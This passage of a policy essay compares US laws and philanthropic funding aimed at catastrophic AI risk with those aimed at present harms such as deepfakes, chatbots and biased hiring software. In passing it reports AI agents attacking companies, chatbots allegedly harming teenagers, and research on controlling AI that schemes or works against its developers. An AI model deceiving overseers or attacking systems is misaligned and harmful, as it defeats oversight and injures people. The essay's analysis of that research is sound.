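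The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a complaint. The act puts no duties on the companies whose software generates the images, and large platforms, including Meta and Google, supported it. Civil liberties groups objected that people could abuse the removal process to suppress lawful posts. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (March 2026) called it the only major federal law directly about AI.

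The GUARD Act is much more demanding. It would ban AI companions for minors, make companies verify the age of every user, and impose fines of up to $100,000 per violation. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, which warned that companies afraid of the fines would shut young people out of useful tools. No senator on the Judiciary Committee voted against the bill. Senator Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or self-harm watched the vote in April 2026.

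A bill can win a unanimous committee vote and still be far from becoming law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the Senate passed a bill in January letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and that the House passed a package on children's online safety in June. Neither chamber had accepted the other's bill when the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four child-safety bills in August. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Members of Congress agree that children need protection from chatbots but disagree on how strict the rules should be.

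California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed outside audits and a way to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards to the largest models even for harmless uses, while smaller models might be just as dangerous.

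A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It defines catastrophic risk as the danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which doesn't require an outside audit or a shutdown mechanism.

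New York's RAISE Act was weakened before it became law. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban, reduce the fines and bring the rest closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

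Illinois then adopted one of the duties California had dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to plan for serious risks and undergo independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The legislature passed it in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. He said Congress had not passed a similar law because many of its members were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

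In Congress, S. 2938 would set up a federal program to test and monitor advanced AI and require developers to take part before deploying their systems. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. A year later they asked for a vote, arguing that recent attacks by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes two other bipartisan proposals that gained attention that month. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran want AI systems to have a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte have a broader bill, the Frontier Act. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

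The votes in the table suggest that majority opposition among legislators is not usually why frontier bills fail. SB 1047 passed with comfortable majorities, but the governor vetoed it. S. 2938 has never had a floor vote, so the number of senators who support it is unknown.

### The collapse of broad anti-bias laws

Colorado's AI Act addressed a present harm but did not become a model for other states, which suggests that present harms are not simply easier to legislate on. Legislators passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Developers and the employers, banks and others using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those users would also have had to assess a system's effects and tell people when it contributed to a decision against them.

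The law met resistance immediately, and even the governor who signed it asked legislators to revise it. In 2025 its sponsor proposed weaker versions, but the two sides couldn't agree on one, so the legislature delayed the start date to June 2026 and then substantially narrowed the law before it took effect. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. New York's version also failed, and Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists separate failed New York bills on bias in lending and housing. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act was introduced but has not advanced. Babwah Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

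Legislators seem more willing to pass an AI bill when it covers one industry and one kind of decision. In the first half of 2026, states passed at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI. California's legislature also passed a bill that would require developers of clinical decision software to try to find and reduce biased effects.

### Victims, blame and cost

One popular explanation is that deepfake and child-safety laws address harms with identifiable victims. People tend to do more for a particular person than for a larger number of unknown people. California's new chatbot law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. A legislator who votes against such a bill may have to explain that vote to a grieving family, whereas a future catastrophe has no victims yet who could appear at a hearing.

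This probably helps explain why so many legislators introduce chatbot bills, but it can't be the whole explanation. Broad anti-bias bills failed even though the applicants who say hiring software rejected them are identifiable people too, and more than 15,000 have joined the age-discrimination claims against Workday. California and New York passed frontier-risk laws without any victims of the catastrophes those laws are meant to prevent.

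Deepfake laws also usually penalize the person who misuses AI, not the company that made it. In MultiState's November 2025 count, 110 of the 136 new laws put no duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI. They punished particular uses, applied only to government agencies, or took milder steps, such as setting up a study group. A few of the deepfake laws do require websites to remove images. Utah's law on AI fraud simply clarifies that fraud committed with AI is still fraud.

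Existing criminal law may also have helped deepfake laws pass. Most states already had laws against sharing intimate photographs without consent, so legislators could extend them to fabricated images by changing a definition. A frontier-risk law has to define which models it covers, what counts as a catastrophe, and which agency will read the companies' reports. But this explanation doesn't account for why AI discrimination laws have been harder to pass, since discrimination has been illegal for decades. Nor does blame or legal tradition explain why chatbot laws spread so fast, since they are new and put duties on companies.

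Ambrose (2026) gives a partial explanation in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. She argues that every new technology triggers a reflex to protect children, and that many of the chatbot bills simply copy age checks and content restrictions from social media bills. She thinks these methods work badly, and her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, generally opposes heavy regulation. But a ready-made text and an existing coalition of parents would still make a bill easier to write and pass. Nothing similar existed for frontier models until SB 53, which New York and Illinois then used as a template.

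Cost to industry better explains which bills became law. California offers an unusually good comparison because Newsom acted on both a strict and a milder bill on each subject.

- **Catastrophic risk:** he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025.
- **Children and chatbots:** in October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. That same day he signed SB 243, which requires disclosures, reminders to take a break, and precautions against self-harm.

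Both pairs of bills involved the same state, the same governor and many of the same companies. In each pair, the governor signed the bill that cost companies less and left them freer to offer their products. If the kind of risk had been decisive, he would have signed both child-safety bills and vetoed both frontier bills.

Other states fit this pattern. Connecticut took only whistleblower protection from the California and New York frontier laws, leaving out the risk assessments and incident reports. Texas passed a law in 2025 that forbids using AI to discriminate unlawfully, but only after legislators had removed many of the proposed duties for private companies. The law also says that unequal results alone do not prove an intent to discriminate. Complying with such a prohibition costs an employer much less than doing the yearly assessments in Colorado's original law.

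Low cost is not essential for a law to pass either. Adam's Law and the Illinois act both require outside audits, which companies have to pay for. By 2026, legislatures had apparently become more willing to impose costs on AI companies to protect children and prevent catastrophe, though not to prevent discrimination.

### Lobbying, free speech and party

The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of cost, since companies fight hardest against the bills that would cost them most. They have opposed both kinds of bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, warned that SB 53 and SB 243 could slow AI development (CCIA, 2025), and it joined a coalition against AB 1064. In December 2026 it complained about state proposals that would make developers liable for what users do (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding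 State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

Companies sometimes try to shape a bill instead of blocking it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to word chatbot rules so that the rules exempt some of their main products. If the companies succeed, the number of chatbot laws will overstate how much those laws protect children. Lobbying may therefore affect what the laws require more than how many of them pass.

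Constitutional objections mostly apply to the bills that have done well, so they can't explain the pattern. Deepfake laws restrict what people may publish, and age checks can make adults identify themselves before they read or ask about something lawful. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) sets out the EFF's opposition to another Senate bill, which would require family accounts for children who use chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee approved that bill unanimously anyway. Free speech problems could matter more in court, and some of these laws may not survive there. In 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes.

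Party control explains where the laws passed better than the other factors do. Democrats govern all three states with frontier-risk laws, while chatbot laws have spread in states run by either party. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws listed child safety among the subjects federal officials should leave alone, and Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered states toward it. But the order can't account for the 67 deepfake laws of 2025, since states had passed nearly all of them before he signed it. Frontier regulation isn't simply a Democratic cause either, since it has Republican sponsors in Congress.

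With so few cases, more than one combination of these explanations fits. A bill with sympathetic victims, criminals to blame, low costs for companies and appeal to both parties will probably pass, but TAKE IT DOWN had all four advantages, so its success can't show which of them mattered. The failure of anti-bias bills is also weaker evidence than it looks. MultiState counted about a dozen broad ones in 2025, and none became law. If each had had the average 12 percent chance of passing, all 12 would still have failed about one time in five. California's paired bills are better evidence because fewer other factors differ between them, but they reflect only one governor's preferences.

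The record also gives limited support to the claim that concern about catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. Talk of extinction did not stop states from passing laws on deepfakes and chatbots. Anti-bias bills lost ground while frontier-risk laws passed, as the claim would predict, but only a handful of states considered frontier bills in 2026, whereas 37 considered chatbot bills. If another AI issue took legislators' time away from discrimination, it was more likely child safety, which also concerns present harms.

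### Lawmakers who backed both

Some members of Congress back both kinds of bill. Hawley and Blumenthal lead both the GUARD Act and S. 2938. Lieu, who wants the kill switch, also has a bill with a Republican colleague to increase penalties for financial crimes that use AI. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat who sponsored the bill on lawsuits over sexual deepfakes, have proposed making AI developers liable for harm their products cause.

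Support for a deepfake or child-safety bill doesn't guarantee support for a frontier-risk bill. Senator Ted Cruz sponsored TAKE IT DOWN and the family accounts bill, but he has resisted broad regulation of AI developers. It is hard to tell from votes how common his position is, because 409 members of the House voted for TAKE IT DOWN, including nearly all supporters and opponents of frontier-risk bills. Comparing the cosponsors of each kind of bill would be a better test, since cosponsoring takes more commitment than joining a nearly unanimous vote.

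Hawley and Blumenthal's work shows that the same coalition can support bills on both frontier risk and child safety. They introduced their frontier-risk bill, S. 2938, before their child-safety bill, the GUARD Act, but got the GUARD Act through committee first. Their interest in frontier risk evidently did not prevent progress on child safety, though either bill might have advanced faster if they had worked on it alone.

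### After the midterms

In the 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale (2026). Voters can already see all three harms, or think they can. This fits the view that visible harm attracts politicians to a subject, but it doesn't show that voters reject rules on catastrophic risk.

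In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI policy publication Transformer judged that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups favoring safety rules did well. The groups favoring safety rules may have backed stronger candidates in a good year for Democrats, so their record doesn't prove that voters rewarded a position on AI. Their record may still make legislators less afraid of the industry's campaign spending.

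Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats retook the House. They can now create one, and Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the floor. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If Republican leaders were the main obstacle, at least one frontier bill should get a floor vote in 2027. If cost to industry matters more, the bills that advance should resemble SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but doesn't let regulators stop a release.

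## Funding and research effort on each kind of risk

Money donated to work on one kind of risk can't also fund work on the other, whereas legislators can back bills on both. According to Bristow and colleagues, some safety researchers have disputed that they have more resources than AI ethics researchers. By 2026 these safety researchers' position had become hard to defend, at least for private donations.

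### What donors give

The largest funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organization's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

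The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 11 funders. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many are guesses. The estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is double what it moved in the first half of 2026. Some money also appears twice because one listed funder gives to another.

Nobody seems to publish a similar list for present harms. The largest easily identified commitment is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year program, which averages $100 million a year. The coalition's shared fund is much smaller. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports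 that in May 2026 the fund announced $8 million for its first grantees and $10 million for an open call. Members will also make their own grants, and some of that money might have gone to AI projects even without the coalition.

| Funder | Purpose | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security, field-building | $351M | Over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | $60M | $350M |
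| OpenAI Foundation | "AI resilience" | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | $30M | $100M |
| Humanity AI | Democracy, education, culture, labor, security | Began in the fall | $100M (average) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research on and tests of frontier models | £66M | £60M |

### How classification changes the ratio

If the 11 safety funders spend $1.8 billion in 2026 and Humanity AI spends $100 million, catastrophic risk gets 18 times as much funding as present harms. The ratio depends heavily on how you classify a few large budgets.

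The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts the OpenAI Foundation's whole $250 million AI resilience budget as AI safety funding. But the foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, designed the program to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If it divided the money equally among the four, each would receive $62.5 million.

| Parts of the OpenAI Foundation budget counted as present harms | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Ratio |
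|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800M | $100M | 18 to 1 |
| Young people | $1,738M | $163M | 11 to 1 |
| Young people and cybersecurity | $1,675M | $225M | 7 to 1 |
| All four | $1,550M | $350M | 4 to 1 |

The second and third rows are at least as reasonable as the first, since AI agents have already attacked companies and chatbots have allegedly harmed teenagers. Catastrophic risk gets more money in every row, so that finding is fairly reliable, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

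Funding for present harms also has to be separated from other AI grants. Humanity AI's members only have to make grants in one of its five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), and a grant to improve how schools use AI may not prevent any harm. The same article mentions a group, including the Gates Foundation, that plans to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Counting that would add about $67 million a year to the present-harms total, but the money pays for building AI, not for protecting people from it. The $40.5 million that the OpenAI Foundation gave to 208 community organizations in December 2025 isn't reserved for protecting people from AI either, since the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes those grants as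 unrestricted.

Some grants address both catastrophic risk and present harms. Coefficient recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate a present harm, the attack on Hugging Face. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a separate Coefficient offer of $10–30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and well-being, particularly in poorer countries.

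### Governments and companies

Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030, slightly less than the £66 million it budgeted for 2025–26. When the government dropped "Safety" from the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. But it also set up a team there on criminal misuse, which covers two other present harms, fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute's budget therefore can't be counted entirely as spending on either present harms or catastrophic risk.

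UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, nearly seven times what the institute will get. The strategy is mostly about developing and using AI, so the total is not a measure of spending on present harms. A small part, such as research on making AI decisions explainable, could help people challenge those decisions.

Enforcement is probably the largest omission from the total for spending on present harms. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, had a budget of about $455 million in 2024. If 5 percent of that went to enforcement involving hiring software, it would be about $23 million a year, but the budget doesn't list this spending separately. Agencies rarely report how many of their staff work on AI cases, so nobody can calculate how much they spend on AI enforcement overall.

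AI companies don't usually disclose what they spend on safety, and their promises don't reliably show it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Much of the companies' safety work is also hard to classify as addressing either present harms or catastrophic risk, since the same training can teach a chatbot to refuse requests for a phishing email and for a nerve agent.

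Publications give some idea of the companies' priorities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found that three leading companies published 80 papers on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability. Over that period, the companies focused increasingly on training and testing models before release and less on bias.

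Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' contained them. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and some companies were publishing less on every subject. Google DeepMind's output, for example, dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because it wanted to keep findings from competitors. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of deployed systems on both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but their counts can't show which matters more.

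### What safety and ethics researchers publish

AI safety research receives a lot of money for preventing catastrophe, but most of its publications are about other problems. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 results and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning AI that fails on messy or unusual data. The smallest, on undesirable behavior, included the few papers about superintelligence and extinction.

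The review is good evidence that safety research covers much more than extinction. But its search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and it left out the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. It also predates most of the field's growth.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives newer and much larger counts, from 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified each paper using its title and abstract. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI, and ethics meant work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

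| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, but ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period and their share rose slightly. Safety's gain in share therefore came, on balance, from other AI topics. At the seven conferences that don't specialize in ethics, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2 percent in 2025, while safety reached 6.4 percent. Each percentage point at those conferences represented about 200 papers that year.

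Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrustworthy AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This count understates the effort on catastrophe, because nearly three-quarters of the papers were about interpreting models' internal workings, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to follow human intentions, and some of those researchers surely had catastrophe in mind. It also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

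Silva argues that safety research has overshadowed ethics research and neglects harm to Black people. None of the safety abstracts named Black communities, partly because the definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. But papers focused on race also stayed at 5–7 percent of ethics research, and more than half of them appeared at three small ethics conferences. The boom in safety research seems to have neither displaced this work nor helped it, which is some evidence against the hope that concern about one AI risk spreads to others on its own.

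AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't often work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 6,442 relevant papers at 12 conferences, of which 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They found that 83 percent of co-author collaborations stayed within one field. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 53 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration would exist in any network where a few people write many papers.

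About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both ethics and safety. Some may combine the two fields, while others may have left ethics for safety. Tracking authors from year to year would show how many switched.

Paper counts are also a bad measure of spending. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) points out that a purely computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Ethics researchers do more studies of people, so equal numbers of papers could reflect very unequal spending.

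### Whether donors switched

There is little sign that foundations have moved money from present harms to catastrophic risk. Ten foundations pledged more than $200 million in 2023, and Humanity AI pledged $500 million two years later, while funding for catastrophic risk was also growing fast. These figures are pledges rather than payments, and the later one covers a wider range of subjects, but foundations that were losing interest in present harms would be unlikely to make a larger pledge.

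The donors are also mostly different. None of Humanity AI's ten members is among the 11 funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so Ford and MacArthur do not appear to have moved their AI money to research on superintelligence. Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for more than nine-tenths of the expected increase in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's AI grants seem largely to add to its other giving rather than replace it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* projects that around $1 billion of Coefficient's AI grants in 2026 will come from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, and that the amount from other donors more than doubled to over $200 million. Its global health spending should have fallen if AI grants had replaced it, but GiveWell reports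 that Coefficient increased its funding for GiveWell's recommendations to $175 million in 2026. However, that is less than Coefficient gave on GiveWell's advice in 2022, and it might have given more without the AI grants.

The OpenAI Foundation's budget is new in a different way, because it depends on the value of an AI company. Coefficient expects more donors to enter the field, and crowding out is hardest to rule out among these new donors. Suppose an engineer who has grown rich from AI shares asks an adviser where to give $10 million, and chooses research on rogue agents over legal aid for people wrongly denied benefits by software. The loss would not appear in funding totals, because no existing grant would shrink. To detect it, researchers would have to ask new donors what else they had considered.

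Funding for one kind of risk may draw researchers away from the other, even when no money is diverted. Coefficient encourages the organizations it funds to pay higher salaries so they can compete for talent. A young computer scientist who could study either discrimination or deception by AI may find that one job pays twice as much as the other.

If research on present harms does decline, federal grant cuts could easily be another cause. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American computer science, began canceling grants that didn't fit the Trump administration's priorities, including many on diversity and misinformation. Researchers may take years to publish grant-funded work, so Silva's counts, which end in 2025, would hardly reflect those cuts. A fall in ethics papers in 2026 or 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that safety research had displaced them.

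### Compared with spending on AI itself

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested roughly $400 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. The 11 safety funders gave about one seven-hundredth of that amount, and Humanity AI's yearly average is one four-thousandth of it. OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, enough money to cover the safety funders' 2026 spending for almost 140 years.

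Companies expect to earn these investments back, so nobody could simply redirect them to charity. But a legal duty to pay for audits or compensate victims could raise large sums without taking money from either group of donors. If it cost those four companies 0.05 percent of what they invested in 2025, it would raise $200 million, twice what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year.

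## Whether rules for present harms help or delay preparation for catastrophe

Some people who fear catastrophe think that laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software take up time governments need to prepare for it (the reverse distraction claim). Others see such laws as a *stepping stone*. They expect that once governments have learned to audit hiring software and investigate chatbot failures, they will find it easier to regulate models that could kill large numbers of people. Both claims are predictions about the effects of the same laws, so recent policy in Washington and Brussels offers some evidence about which is right.

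### Reasons to expect delay

Governments often write safety rules only after something has gone wrong. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drugmakers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A society can't learn this way from a disaster that kills everybody. If legislators address AI's harms in the order they occur, they may get to the worst one too late.

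Safeguards also take years to build, argues Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He thinks AI could have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government could then do the complicated regulatory work, he argues, and it should start now because it can't acquire the expertise in a few months. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock writes that the problem had apparently surprised the government, which improvised with powers that Congress had never designed for AI.

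Even a willing government needs time to set up AI oversight. Governor Newsom signed two more California bills on AI safety in 2026, as LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus*. One sets a deadline of January 1, 2028, for a scheme in which independent organizations assess the risks of new frontier models. The other gives a state agency until January 1, 2029, to set up a registry of AI auditors. If models capable of mass harm arrive in 2028, the registry may not be ready in time.

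These are good reasons to start preparing for catastrophe early, but they don't show that laws on present harms delay that preparation. Such laws would delay it only if the two competed for the same people, time or votes.

Another argument that rules for present harms delay preparation for catastrophe is that existing law already covers many of these harms, including discrimination and fraud, so a new statute may add little. Hardly any existing law requires a developer to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. But existing legal rights are less useful when victims can't see what the software did. After nearly four years in court, the two sides in the Workday case are still arguing about whether the company's AI scored most of the plaintiffs.

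Finally, lawmakers who have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with AI. Similarly, the psychologist Elke Weber observed that farmers worried about climate change tended to take one precaution and then stop. Legislatures don't clearly behave this way. California passed a chatbot law and SB 53, its frontier-risk law, in the same session and added the two safety bills a year later. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025 but still hasn't passed a frontier-risk law or its other child-safety bills, which looks more like general difficulty in passing AI laws than complacency.

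### Preemption that spares child-safety laws

The reverse distraction claim is most plausible for preemption, when federal law overrides state law. Someone who wants Congress to override state AI laws can weaken the opposition by exempting the popular ones. If the deal keeps state laws that protect children but overrides those on frontier models, concern about a present harm will have helped weaken preparation for catastrophe, even though the people who campaigned to protect children didn't want that.

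Congress had already rejected broader attempts to preempt state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to strip preemption from a budget bill, and a second attempt, in the annual defense bill, also failed (National Law Review, 2026). President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Federal Register, 2025). It also asks two White House advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety.

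The exemption covers only the proposed law, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Frontier-risk laws have no exemption, and although the order never mentions catastrophe, two of its provisions could affect them. One directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The other directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure and reporting. But the only state law the order singles out is Colorado's, which was about discrimination.

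The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) fits the reverse distraction claim better. Its first section is about protecting children, and its last recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development while leaving them free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. On frontier models, it recommends only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them and make plans to address any concerns. It also advises against creating a new body to write AI rules. If Congress followed this advice, developers would no longer have state duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and no equivalent federal duties would replace them.

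Even child-safety laws would have less protection under the framework than under the December order. The framework protects "generally applicable" laws, such as a ban on all child sexual abuse material, including AI images. A state law written only for chatbots might not qualify.

No federal attempt to preempt state AI laws has become law so far. The main attempts have been an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In the proposed statement, released in July, the Federal Trade Commission suggested that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no such power. By then Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one, before any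 court ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The frontier-risk laws of California, New York and Illinois have not been repealed. Colorado's law, which dealt with a present harm, lost most of its force while the federal government was attacking it, although the state's legislators had been trying to revise it since 2024. Events so far therefore do not support the reverse distraction claim, although the text of the March framework does.

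### Exchanging state laws for federal ones

Later proposals offered something in return for preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to independent assessments. For three years, it would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the override would cover the three states' frontier-risk laws, a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and part of another on labeling AI content.

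Safety groups objected even though the draft dealt with the risk they cared about most. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophe and loss of control but opposed the preemption, partly because states had already done much more on child safety and consumer protection. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. No existing law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts might read it to cover much more than the three states' frontier laws. He would accept Congress replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal rules on the same subjects.

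Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes close to that. They introduced it on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could keep their laws protecting minors. In November Trahan proposed going further, with a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place.

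The FRONTIER Act and the March framework both override state frontier-risk laws but spare at least some state child-safety laws. The framework would leave less protection against catastrophe than there is now, while the FRONTIER Act would probably leave more. The difference depends on whether Congress replaces the state laws it removes, not on the exemption for child safety.

A Senate bill might have gone further than either. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, again in a bill that would override state laws. By late September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz blamed a lack of bipartisan agreement on the text, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz and his Democratic partner,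 Amy Klobuchar, had already worked on present harms, leading the Senate's work on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That experience evidently hadn't discouraged them from taking up frontier risk, though it wasn't enough to produce a deal.

### What carries over from one kind of rule to the other

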